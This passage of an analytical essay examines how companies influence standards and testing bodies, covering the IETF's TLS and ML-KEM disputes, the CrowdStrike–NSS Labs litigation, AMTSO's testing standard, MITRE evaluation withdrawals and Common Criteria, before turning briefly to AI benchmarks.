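The IETF has no members, so a company can't join it. Anyone can take part by signing up to a working group's mailing list, according to the rules that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quotes on his website, cr.yp.to (2026). A vendor's chief engineer and a student have the same formal standing. Participants are supposed to look for "the best solution for the whole Internet", even if a different one would suit their employers better.

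That alone wouldn't stop a company from signing up 200 of its staff, and neither would OWASP's rule of one vote per person, so the IETF tries not to vote at all. Chairs sometimes ask a meeting to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly where opinion lies without producing a number. Decisions rest on rough consensus. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if nobody has answered the five, while one with five in favour and a hundred against may reach it if the group has already dealt with everything the hundred have raised. Under that rule, the steel industry's 230 silent recruits in *Allied Tube* should have made no difference.

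The chairs decide whether the group has answered an objection, so the rule shifts power from people who can bring many supporters to a meeting to the people who run it. Resnick notes that many chairs have little experience of leading large volunteer groups. A participant who thinks the chairs have misjudged can appeal to the area director who supervises the group, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The board of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, hears only complaints that the procedures themselves are inadequate.

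Participants must also disclose any patents they know of that they or their employers hold on a proposal. Otherwise a company could steer a group towards a method it owned and later charge everyone for using it. Outsiders can report patents too, as Simon Josefsson did for an encryption method called ML-KEM, according to the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*. The rule informs people but does not block proposals. The IESG (2026) listed the patent declarations when it asked for final comments on the ML-KEM document, which then went ahead.

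### Two seats in ten

The IETF chooses its leaders through a nominating committee rather than an election. The committee's ten voting members come from a random draw among experienced volunteers, and no more than two may have the same primary affiliation. The committee picks one candidate for each open place on the IESG, the IAB and two other boards, and other bodies confirm its choices.

One company can therefore hold at most two of the committee's ten votes, so at least three companies would have to act together to control six. Without the limit, a company could improve its chance of control by persuading more employees to volunteer. A company that supplied 30% of a large pool of volunteers would have about a 5% chance of getting six or more seats in any one draw, and one that supplied half the pool would have a 38% chance. An appendix to the IETF's eligibility rules includes calculations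 of the risk of capture with and without the limit.

The limit is based on primary affiliation, so it might miss a self-employed consultant who earns most of her income from one company. It also covers only the committee, not the leaders the committee picks or the working group chairs who judge consensus.

### A request to keep reading encrypted traffic

Companies with a lot to lose from TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, put these rules under pressure. When a browser connects to a server, the two must first agree on a secret key. In older versions, the browser could make up a secret and send it encrypted with the server's long-term public key, a method known as the RSA handshake. Anyone with a copy of the matching private key could decrypt the traffic, including recordings made years earlier. Banks and other companies with large data centres relied on this, giving the private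 key to devices that checked internal traffic for intruders and faults as it passed.

TLS 1.3 replaced the RSA handshake with ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides create new key material for each connection and then discard it. As a result, a thief who steals the server's long-term key can't use it to decrypt old recordings of traffic, but the bank's monitoring devices can't decrypt the traffic either.

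Green, Droms and colleagues (2017) agreed in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* that the new method was better in nearly all ways, but objected that it did not work with companies' existing monitoring tools. They proposed that servers inside a data centre reuse one Diffie-Hellman key, which the company could copy to its monitoring devices as before.

Supporters argued that firms in some industries could not meet their regulatory duties without reading their own traffic. Russ Housley, a former IETF chair who co-wrote the draft, said that the proposal used the same algorithms and key sizes as TLS 1.3 and was much better than leaving traffic inside the data centre unencrypted. A critic on the mailing list called this a false choice, because a company controls the computers in its own data centre and can inspect traffic there after the receiving machine has decrypted it. This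 was a good answer on security, but the approach would probably have required new software on many servers and reduced sales for vendors whose devices only passively monitored traffic.

When an early version came up in November 2016, a participant who signed as Yoav (2016) asked what its supporters wanted, since TLS 1.3 already allowed a server to behave this way, and wondered whether they just wanted a document describing the behavior. They may well have wanted one, because a bank can ask its suppliers to follow a published standard and can show that standard to a regulator.

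A browser might not know that a server was reusing its key and sharing it with other machines. A second draft, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, dealt with that problem by requiring both the browser and the server to opt in before anyone else could read the session. But users might not be free to refuse, because if browsers supported the option, an employer or a government that controlled the network could block anyone who didn't turn it on.

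Neither draft became an IETF standard. Green and colleagues submitted the first as individuals, but the working group never adopted it, and it expired in January 2018. Under rough consensus, a working group can reject a proposal without a vote, because a proposal lapses if it doesn't win enough agreement.

The outcome reflects well on the rules. The change was refused even though a former IETF chair helped write the proposal and large companies wanted it. But industry was not united. Companies that make browsers or run public websites had little to gain from a weaker TLS, so the refusal does not show what would happen if nearly every large employer wanted the same thing.

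### The ETSI variant and forum shopping

Supporters got their variant from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members are organisations rather than individuals. In October 2018, ETSI published a specification for "enterprise TLS", or eTLS, which brought back the static key that the IETF had removed. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) presents eTLS as a variant of TLS 1.3 for company networks and data centres.

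*TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, a draft submitted to the IETF, accused ETSI of deliberately weakening TLS and advised browsers not to connect to servers that appeared to use the variant. A browser may be able to detect such a server, because a server that reuses its key sends the same public value in each connection. In a message quoted by Nico Williams (2018) in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, Tony Arcieri pointed out that a monitoring device with the static key could resume a session it had decrypted and impersonate the user. A device meant only to read a bank's traffic could therefore send a payment instruction. Critics had raised the same problem with the earlier IETF proposal, and Arcieri thought ETSI had not dealt with it.

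Forum shopping means taking a proposal that one body has refused to a second, more accommodating body, much as a company might look for a lenient auditor. The eTLS case shows why it is hard to prevent. As Yoav had noticed, the companies already had the technique and needed only a respectable document that described it. The IETF could refuse to publish the technique under its own name, but it could not stop ETSI from doing so, and ETSI even kept "TLS" in the variant's name.

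The refusal still did some good, because ordinary TLS 1.3 kept its ephemeral keys and nobody who followed the IETF's standard had to support the variant. A company that wanted static keys had to take extra steps to use them. Forum shopping does more damage where buyers treat the two bodies' approval as equivalent, or where the first body drops its objections because it expects the second to approve the proposal anyway.

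### ML-KEM alone or with an older method

The dispute of 2025–26 was again about how a browser and a server agree on a key, and the working group eventually agreed to publish. TLS normally uses elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), which a large quantum computer could break. Spies can record traffic now and decrypt it once they have such a machine. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST standardised in August 2024, is designed to withstand quantum computers.

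The cautious way to introduce ML-KEM is a hybrid. The browser and the server agree on one secret with ECC and another with ML-KEM, and combine the two into the key. The connection stays private unless an attacker breaks both methods. In 2024, Deirdre Connolly, one of the TLS working group's chairs, proposed adding an option to use ML-KEM alone while keeping the hybrid available.

Bernstein has opposed the proposal since the working group considered adopting it. On cr.yp.to (2026), he compares ECC to a seatbelt because it costs little and helps if the new method fails. His best example is SIKE, another method designed to resist quantum computers. Google and Cloudflare used it in a hybrid with ECC to encrypt tens of millions of real connections before researchers publicly broke it, and ECC kept those connections private. Keeping ECC adds 32 bytes to the 1,184-byte key in the commonly used size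 of ML-KEM, an increase of less than 3%. Bernstein estimates that someone who used a $75 monthly data allowance entirely on ML-KEM exchanges would need about two cents' worth of extra computing to add ECC to all of them.

Supporters had trouble showing a technical need for the simpler version. A February 2026 draft said that it helped devices with little computing power and could pass through old network equipment, but a revision dropped both claims within a day. Supporters continued to argue that there was demand for it. An employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that the agency was looking for products that support ML-KEM alone. A Cisco employee wrote that Cisco would implement it because it was what customers were "willing to buy". According to Ivezic, the bodies that set standards for Wi-Fi and for open mobile networks also supported publication, and the mobile phone standards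 group 3GPP asked for a stable document to refer to.

In the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Viktor Dukhovni (2026) argued that publication would only tell people who had chosen to use ML-KEM alone how to do it. Companies had already built it into products, so refusing to publish would not have removed it from the internet. The eTLS episode supports that argument, since determined buyers and sellers found another publisher in that case.

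Bernstein also suspects the NSA's motives, because it has a record of weakening encryption standards and he thinks it probably knows how to break more of the new methods than the public does. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, replied in a Hacker News discussion, *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025), that this theory makes no sense. The NSA requires the same method for the US government's own top-secret information, and he sees no place in ML-KEM's mathematics for a back door that only the NSA could use. That makes sabotage unlikely, but the seatbelt argument still applies, because ML-KEM could have an accidental weakness that nobody has found yet.

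News in late 2026 concerned both halves of the hybrid. US agencies warned that AI laboratories had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) concludes that this probably means an advance against common elliptic curves, including the one in the main TLS hybrid. Anthropic had separately published a faster attack on lattice problems, the family on which ML-KEM depends. Latacora calls it impressive but not a practical break, because the speed-up appears only at sizes much larger than ML-KEM's. If elliptic curves are weakening, keeping one in the hybrid adds less protection than Bernstein supposed. But a hybrid is still at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone, and few people could have said a year earlier which half would come under attack first.

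### Three last calls and an unpublished count

The working group's other chairs, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, asked in April 2025 whether it should adopt Connolly's draft. By Bernstein's count, 20 people supported adoption, two supported it with conditions and seven objected. The chairs declared consensus, and a later review for the IESG reached the same conclusion.

After a working group adopts a draft, the chairs issue a "last call" for objections before publication. This draft needed three. After the first, in November 2025, the chairs wrote that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is" (*Complaint regarding recent TLS chair actions*). They asked again in February 2026. Andrew Lee (2026), who was recruiting opponents, put the result at 22 to 21 against publication. Nadim Kobeissi (2026), a cryptographer who had formally analysed ML-KEM in TLS, asked the chairs to treat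 his objection as blocking. David Adrian, a supporter who works for Google, answered that "Rough consensus is not veto-based."

For the third call, which opened on 24 June, the chairs asked whether the group should publish a document on ML-KEM alone. In the IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026), they promised to drop the draft if there was no rough consensus. Both sides then sought more support. Bernstein set up a web page asking people to join the mailing list and object, and Lee appealed to another list. Six NSA employees supported publication, according to cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). One of them, Mike Jenkins, had never written to the group's list before, although another post in the thread (2026) says that he attends IETF meetings. Peter Gutmann (2026), a security researcher, wrote that the IETF votes in practice, whatever it calls the procedure, and that both sides had tried to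 stack this vote.

On 19 July, Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. Ivezic reports that supporters outnumbered opponents overall, while Bernstein counts 82 opponents and says they were the majority. Salowey put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already been taking part or had shown expertise, and did not rely on the raw total.

Discounting newcomers is a sensible defence against a packed meeting, and it works equally against the NSA's staff and Bernstein's recruits, but outsiders cannot check how the chairs applied it. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's work on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would release no further analysis. Ivezic considers the decision defensible but criticises this refusal, arguing that the chairs should have explained the fraction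 they published.

The fraction was also the wrong thing to rely on. By Bernstein's own figures, 20 of the 29 people who responded in April 2025 (69%) supported adoption without conditions, about the same share. Resnick's test is whether the group has answered the objections. The group had answered some of them. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who opposed the draft in November, later said that a new version had resolved his technical points. But the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. A short public list of the main objections, with the chairs' reply to each, would have been better evidence of rough consensus than "7/10".

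Bernstein has also appealed repeatedly. In October 2025 he complained to the IAB (2025) that area directors could discuss appeals in secret and leave a dispute to a single director. In an April 2026 complaint on cr.yp.to (2026), he objected that Paul Wouters, then an area director, had written of more than 30 supporters when the adoption call had produced at most 22. The IAB denied his most recent appeal on 30 June. According to Lee, the IAB wrote in its response that Wouters "did not accurately describe the record". Wouters (2026) replied that critics were quoting the response misleadingly and that the IAB had issued a clarification.

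### Approved but not recommended

The IESG has since approved the draft. In mid-October 2026 it was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication as an RFC, according to the IETF's page for Connolly (2026), *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*. It will be an Informational document, not a standard. The official register of TLS options will mark ML-KEM alone "N" under "Recommended", which means the IETF has made no statement on whether it is suitable. The IESG approved the hybrid draft, *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, at the higher status of Proposed Standard, and the main version of the hybrid is marked "Y".

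The opponents lost the argument over publication but won a concession on the label. Its value depends on who reads it. Lange warned that people would take any RFC as the IETF's endorsement, and Bernstein expects purchasing managers never to see the "N". The *Hydrolevel* case gives them some support, since salesmen there effectively used a letter on ASME's stationery that ASME itself had never checked. The IETF has at least printed its reservation in the document, where a careful buyer can find it. Another IETF working group went further and allowed lattice methods in OpenPGP, an email encryption standard, only as part of a hybrid.

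The evidence for vendor capture is weak. The NSA is a customer, and although vendors want to sell to it, no single company stands to gain much from ML-KEM without ECC. The document also keeps the safer option, which the official register recommends. The stronger complaint is that the proposal advanced because a large buyer wanted it, even though its technical benefits were small.

### Who pays the individuals

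The main objection to the IETF's model is that participants do not act purely as individuals. An engineer may speak for herself on the mailing list, but her employer usually pays for her hours and travel, and decides whether she can spend another year on a draft. The Cisco employee who cited what customers would buy was giving his employer's commercial reasons, and no rule forbade it.

Most of the available figures on affiliations come from Bernstein, who chose them to make a case. He named eight early supporters of the ML-KEM draft. Four worked for government agencies in the US, Britain and Canada, and the others for Google, Ericsson, a military-funded laboratory and a small consultancy. He also listed seven IAB members, a majority of the board, who worked for Cisco, Cloudflare, Nokia, Google, Comcast, Zscaler and the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre. He calls them all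 employees of defence contractors, a term that could cover almost any large technology firm. He does not list the objectors' employers in the same way, so we can't tell from his figures whether the two sides differed in affiliation.

His IAB list supports the general objection, since organisations with a stake in internet standards employ most of the people who hear appeals. But the seven people on it have seven different employers. Cisco and Nokia are competitors, and neither could get its way on the IAB without persuading people who work for other organisations. This mix of employers is probably the model's real protection. It fails when most employers want the same thing, which is also when an outsider most needs an independent hearing.

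There is a closer tie at the consultancy Akayla. Its president is Housley, who supported publication, and cr.yp.to reports that its treasurer is Turner, one of the chairs. Peter Yee, one of the six NSA supporters, also works there. Akayla has received a modest $210,000 in military contracts since 2023. Salowey announced the decision to publish, but Turner had announced the result of the adoption call, when the proposal could most easily have lapsed. The nominating committee's limit of two people per employer does not stop a chair from judging consensus on a proposal when his colleagues have taken sides.

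Time may matter more than any of these ties. Bernstein complains that chairs listen to a majority of "those who can afford to keep showing up to IETF", and the ML-KEM dispute partly supports him. Objectors had to restate their case in three last calls over eight months, and the appeals took longer still. Employees whose jobs include standards work can keep this up indefinitely, but unpaid participants, though they can take part for free by email, can do so only while they have spare time. The rules for the nominating committee also favour such employees, since most volunteers qualify by attending three of the last five meetings, chairing a group or writing RFCs. Online attendance now counts, which saves the air fare, but a meeting still takes a week.

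## Security product tests: when tested companies write the rules, sue or withdraw

Participants at the IETF argue over how companies should build products. Product testers check whether finished products work as advertised, so a bad result can quickly cost a named company sales. In the past decade, security vendors have written rules for the testers, sued one of them, forbidden tests in their licences and stopped entering some tests. Product testing resembles AI evaluation more closely than the earlier cases do, because in both, outsiders test products whose makers control access, partly fund the testers and advertise the results.

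### How a test works and how a vendor can influence it

The products in these disputes protect endpoints, the computers and phones that people use. In a static test, each product scans a folder of malicious files and the tester counts how many it detects. In a dynamic test, the tester tries to run the malware on a computer while the product tries to stop it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is a non-profit whose members include both vendors and testers. Its *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) says dynamic tests are more realistic because they mimic what happens on a victim's machine.

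A dynamic test begins with samples, which may be files, web links or other objects. The tester confirms that each sample is a real threat before exposing the products to it. Logs record what the malware changed and how each product reacted. Before publishing, the tester may show each vendor its results and let it dispute them.

Many products now rely partly on the vendor's servers, for example to look up a suspicious file. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing In-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) warns that testers can no longer run every product under exactly the same conditions or repeat a test later, because they cannot freeze the vendors' servers. Through its servers, a vendor can also change its product during a test, or switch part of it off.

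A vendor has other ways to gain an advantage. If it sees the malware samples early, it can add them to its list of known threats, and if it commissions the test, it may be able to choose them. It can supply a "golden sample", a version of the product built to score well that ordinary customers never receive. It can also program the product to behave differently when it recognises file or folder names that testers use. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) has rules on all four practices. AMTSO's members evidently thought these practices were possible, but the rules don't show how common they are.

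A product's settings also affect its test results. A product that blocks every unfamiliar program will stop more attacks, but in an office it would also stop people from working. A test is unfair if the tester lets one vendor choose strict settings but leaves another product on its defaults.

Even an honest dispute can change a ranking. Suppose two products each block 190 of 200 samples, or 95%, but miss different ones. The first vendor persuades the tester that four of the samples its product missed were not real threats, and the tester removes them from both products' results. The first product now scores 190 of 196, or 96.9%. The second, which had blocked those four, drops to 186 of 196, or 94.9%. The correction may be right, but if the second vendor had no chance to dispute its own misses, the gap may come from the procedure rather than the products.

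### CrowdStrike's attempt to block a report

NSS Labs, a company in Austin, Texas, ran public tests of competing products and sold the reports to users and vendors. It did not charge vendors to take part in these tests, according to NSS Labs (2019). Vendors could also hire it to test a single product privately and keep the findings confidential. This private work gave NSS Labs a reason to stay on good terms with companies it rated in public.

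In April 2016, the security vendor CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs for a private test of Falcon, its endpoint product. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that CrowdStrike later ended the arrangement because it doubted the quality of the tests, which had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then tested Falcon publicly with a copy from a reseller. CrowdStrike disconnected Falcon's cloud service before the test ended. On 10 February 2017, it asked a federal court to stop NSS Labs from presenting the results at the RSA Conference, a security industry event that began four days later.

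The US District Court for the District of Delaware refused on 13 February. The judge wrote in the court's *Memorandum* that NSS Labs' report seemed to rest on the public test, not on confidential information from the private one. The testers had also treated Falcon as a black box, measuring how it performed against attacks without revealing how it worked, so the report gave away no trade secrets.

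The judge thought an order blocking publication would hurt NSS Labs more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike. Security products change so fast that a delayed report might interest nobody, and a tester could hardly stay in business if any vendor that questioned its methods could stop publication. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could publish evidence against them, and buyers would learn from the dispute how far to trust NSS Labs.

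CrowdStrike had also relied on its licence, which barred customers from giving outsiders access to Falcon and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of it. A term like this could stop most independent testing if courts enforced it against testers. The judge saw no evidence that NSS Labs had known about the reseller's contract. Even if the reseller had broken it, the breach had already happened and could no longer be prevented. The ruling left open whether the term was valid, but it cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that restrict performance assessments, as a sign of the public's interest in such reviews.

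NSS Labs published its report on 14 February 2017 and graded CrowdStrike's Falcon poorly (SecurityWeek, *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*, 2017). In May 2019, NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised as part of a confidential settlement. It said that the test had been incomplete and that Falcon was "not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled".

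Outsiders can't tell whether NSS Labs made the retraction because it had found a mistake or because it wanted a settlement. A product with its defences switched off will let attacks through, so the retraction makes it harder to see CrowdStrike simply as a vendor suppressing bad news. But SecurityWeek reported that NSS Labs had earlier published a step-by-step rebuttal of CrowdStrike's complaints, and it reversed its position only when it settled after two years of litigation. CrowdStrike had also helped to make the test incomplete by disconnecting its product. For those two years, buyers had a rating that NSS Labs later disowned, and the public argument the judge had recommended did not settle who was right.

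NSS Labs' *Advanced Endpoint Protection Comparative Report* (2018) listed CrowdStrike under "Unverified Products" and cautioned buyers against deploying its endpoint products without a comprehensive evaluation. This kind of notice gives vendors a reason to cooperate, because a vendor that stays out of a test may still be named in the report. But NSS Labs and CrowdStrike were still in a legal dispute, so a sceptical reader might have taken the warning for retaliation. A copy of the report is on the website of Trend Micro, one of the vendors whose products it rated.

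### The boycott allegation

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under US competition law. It alleged that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer had called vendors together in San Francisco in February 2017, the month of the fight over the Falcon report. The vendors had allegedly agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester that did not follow it. NSS Labs did not follow the standard because it required testers to show vendors a plan in advance. NSS Labs argued that vendors could then tailor their products to the test, and buyers would think the products safer than they were.

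NSS Labs' best evidence was an email that, according to the complaint, Mark Kennedy of Symantec sent to AMTSO's members on 19 May 2018, shortly after the standard's adoption. Kennedy wrote that Symantec would use the standard for every test it commissioned privately and would not deal with a testing company that didn't follow it. Other vendors allegedly made similar announcements at an AMTSO meeting two days later. The agenda for a June meeting included an item called "Driving Adoption: Companies Requiring AMTSO Standards".

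TechTarget reported that CrowdStrike, Symantec and AMTSO denied the allegations. CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play testing organization" and said it obtained products by fraud. AMTSO says it created the standard to make testing fair for vendors and transparent for businesses and consumers. It argues that a badly run test misleads buyers and forces vendors to spend money on passing tests instead of detecting threats, and that testers and vendors can avoid many errors by talking to each other.

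A company may generally decide for itself which laboratory to hire. Competition law applies when rivals agree on whom to avoid, because a tester can survive losing one vendor more easily than losing all of them. Kennedy's email shows what Symantec intended to do. That he sent it to the other members suggests they had an agreement but doesn't prove it.

### What AMTSO's standard requires

Ten of the 15 people listed as helping to develop the June 2019 version of the standard worked for security vendors, including Kennedy, and two worked for testing laboratories. AMTSO adopted that version while the suit was pending. It says it listed the contributors' employers to demonstrate the group's "openness and balance". An NSS Labs employee had contributed to an earlier version.

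Under the 2019 version, a tester must give notice of its plan between five business days and two months before the test starts. It can either post the plan on AMTSO's website or write to every vendor whose product it might include. The plan describes the purpose, method and scoring of the test, the types of threat and the general origin of the samples. It should not be so detailed that a vendor could unfairly influence the result.

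Advance notice mainly protects vendors, who can check that the tester has the right version of their product and knows how to set it up. NSS Labs' objection is partly valid, especially where vendors get two months' warning, because vendors who know which types of threat will be tested have less to prepare for. But they do not get the samples, and five days is little time to redesign a product. On 20 May 2026, for example, the laboratory MRG Effitas gave notice of a test that it began on 26 May.

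A vendor may ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester can refuse unless the test plan offers an opt-out. This right to refuse is one of the standard's most valuable protections for readers, because vendors that expect a poor result have the most reason to avoid a test. The protection is weaker where a licence forbids testing. Under the standard, participating vendors are not supposed to interfere with a tester's use of "legally obtained" products, but a vendor can argue that a copy used in breach of its licence doesn't qualify. A vendor that blocks access anyway risks little more than losing its participant status.

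The disclosure rules are the clearest gain for readers. When a tester publishes a result, it must state who funded the test, how it acquired the products and what conflicts of interest it knows of. If the company that commissioned the test also supplied or chose the samples, the tester must say so. It must also list other services that the vendors could have bought from it, which would cover private tests like those NSS Labs sold. But it doesn't have to reveal which vendors bought these services or how much they paid, so readers can't tell whether the top-scoring vendor is also the tester's largest customer. AMTSO checks only public tests, and vendors can keep bad private results to themselves.

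Vendors get further rights if they become "participants", and the tester may not charge extra for this. In return, they must disclose conflicts of interest, any feature they know prevents accurate testing, and any significant difference between the product under test and the one they sell. They can then inspect how the tester has configured their product, and AMTSO publishes their comments on the result. The tester may reply once to each comment, and its report must link to the page where the comments appear.

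These rights protect vendors, but they also help readers. Inspecting the configuration before the report came out could have exposed the fault that NSS Labs admitted in 2019. Published comments create the open exchange that the Delaware judge wanted, where buyers can find both sides.

Vendors must make disclosures only if they choose to participate in a test. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight vendors, of which only Avast and Avira became participants. The laboratory tested the other six, including Microsoft, ESET and Symantec, without those disclosures. AMTSO still confirmed that the test complied with version 1.3 of its standard. A vendor with a golden sample may therefore be able to avoid revealing it by declining to participate.

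The standard also requires testers to treat all products equally, whoever commissioned the test. Showing the samples in advance to only some vendors is unfair, and so is testing one product with outdated software while its rivals receive updates. If a product fails in an obviously strange way, such as its detection rate falling from 90% to zero within a month, the tester must try to contact the vendor before calling it defective.

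In one large exception, a tester may offer previews, evidence and disputes only to clients that buy additional consultancy from it. It must announce this policy in the plan and, if some vendors lacked access to the dispute process, mark that clearly beside the scores. In the example of the two products that each blocked 190 samples, the first vendor could have gained its two-point lead by paying for the right to object. Readers would know from the note that the procedure was unequal, but they couldn't work out how much this had changed the scores. A better rule would give all tested vendors equal access to the dispute process.

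AMTSO alone decides whether a test complies, although vendors outnumber testers among its members. Its confirmation covers the test's procedure, not the accuracy of the results. AMTSO also promises to publicly defend compliant tests against accusations of improper behaviour, and to support testers' right to obtain and test any anti-malware product. That help could be useful to a small laboratory in a dispute with a large vendor, if AMTSO were willing to oppose one of its own members.

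### How the suit and NSS Labs ended

In June 2019, the US Justice Department joined the argument, but only on whether AMTSO qualified for an exemption under a 2004 act. US law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal without proof of harm. The act exempts standards bodies from that rule if they meet certain conditions, including a balance of interests so that no single group dominates. AMTSO claimed the exemption, though it admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members.

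The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) argued that AMTSO should have to prove it qualified. It cited *Allied Tube* and *Hydrolevel* on the danger of letting interested companies control a standard. It also pointed out that a 70% voting threshold does not protect a minority if one group holds an overwhelming share of the votes. The filing did not address whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

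*Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe, notes that vendors also outnumber testers in the market. It says the exemption would be of little use if a standards body had to go to trial to claim it. The lawyers are right that any open organisation in this industry will attract more vendors than testers. But such an organisation could require separate majorities of vendors and testers to approve a rule, so that neither group could impose one on the other.

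The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in August 2019 without deciding whether AMTSO was exempt. Its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* found no facts suggesting that AMTSO had done more than adopt a voluntary standard by a member vote. ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs' lawyer suggested that ESET had wanted even tighter restrictions, but the complaint did not include this claim, nor did it show how much of the market the defendants controlled.

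The judge gave NSS Labs a chance to fix these gaps. At this stage, a court decides only whether the plaintiff has alleged enough, and neither side has to prove its facts yet, so the ruling does not show that there was no boycott. The fact that the standard was voluntary does not settle much either, because a testing standard could become as hard to refuse as the electrical code in *Allied Tube* if most large vendors insisted on it.

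NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October, and the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. NSS Labs dropped the case on 3 December, the day before its response was due, according to Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019). NSS Labs had already released CrowdStrike from the suit as part of their settlement. Its chief executive, Jason Brvenik, explained the decision by saying that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and that vendors were working better with testers. That may be true, but a company that expected to lose would also have had reason to say so.

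Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* records that AMTSO asked for its legal costs and didn't get them, so lawsuits can put pressure on a standards body as well as a tester.

The evidence that vendors had captured AMTSO is mixed. They dominated its membership and the drafting of its standard, and at least one vendor said it would shun testers that didn't comply. But the standard lets a laboratory test a product against its maker's wishes, and it requires disclosures that some vendors would probably prefer to avoid. The standard's worst feature, paid access to disputes, benefits testers as well as the vendors that can afford it.

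NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020. It blamed the effects of Covid-19 in a one-sentence notice, and employees learned that afternoon that they were losing their jobs without severance pay, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* reported that former employees said the company's financial troubles began before the pandemic. The private equity firm Consecutive had quietly bought NSS Labs a year before it closed.

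There is no good evidence that a boycott caused NSS Labs to close. The company claimed lost revenue in its complaint but gave the court little detail, and the lawsuits must have cost money too. Two years after the closure, a non-profit made more than 800 of NSS Labs' reports and research papers available for free, which had previously been open only to paying subscribers. The archive can't replace a laboratory that tests new products, however, because security products change fast and old tests are useful mostly as history.

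### Three large vendors leave MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also tests endpoint products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, named after its catalogue of methods that real attackers use. In each round, MITRE imitates specific attacker groups and records how the products respond. In the 2025 round, it imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda, and included an attack on cloud systems for the first time.

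Fewer vendors now volunteer for MITRE's evaluations. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would stay out that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

All three said they needed the resources elsewhere. SentinelOne (2025) wanted to prioritize its own product work, though it praised the tests for having set the standard in the past. Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing staff. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* broadly accepts this explanation and adds market conditions and other investments as likely causes.

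The explanation is plausible, because preparing for a simulated attack takes skilled people away from other work. But the companies may also have withdrawn to protect a good record. Palo Alto Networks said its product had detected every technique in the previous two rounds, without delays or changes to its settings, so it had little to gain from a third test and could easily have done worse. The steady decline in participation since 2022 also suggests that many vendors doubted the publicity was worth the effort.

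CrowdStrike advertises "100% detection. 100% protection" in MITRE's evaluation, in a newer banner above an old press release about an award from another tester (CrowdStrike, 2019). An expert quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only the favourable parts of its results, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a contest instead of a chance to improve. The warning is a reason for buyers to look at the full results, though it does not prove that any particular claim is false.

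MITRE's evaluations now concentrate on protection and the quality of alerts, according to SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations results bared*. As in the OWASP Benchmark, a product should gain nothing by raising an alarm at everything. The change should make the results more useful to buyers, but it may not bring vendors back, because a harder test makes a poor result more likely.

In 2025, MITRE published a new result for CrowdStrike but not for Microsoft. MRG Effitas included Microsoft's Defender in its 2026 test even though Microsoft had not become a participant. Voluntary tests get better cooperation from companies and probably use more accurate product settings, but companies can leave gaps in the comparison by declining to take part.

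### Common Criteria: licensed laboratories that vendors pay

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Vendors have more reason to take part than in MITRE's tests, because some government buyers require a certificate. The vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, so Common Criteria is another issuer-pays system. The laboratory checks the product against its documented security claims and sends its findings to a national certification body, which reviews them and issues the certificate.

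The laboratory needs to keep its licence as well as its customers, and the certification body makes the final decision. That body's official review is therefore the main safeguard, but it works only if the body has enough time and expertise to notice when a laboratory has been too easy on a customer.

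## AI benchmarks funded or shaped by the companies they rank

AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the national bodies that review Common Criteria tests. The group that writes a benchmark often also runs the models and announces the scores. Developers quote good scores when they launch a product, as Contrast did with its result on the OWASP Benchmark. Some developers have paid for the questions, bought services from the organisation that ranks them, or tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

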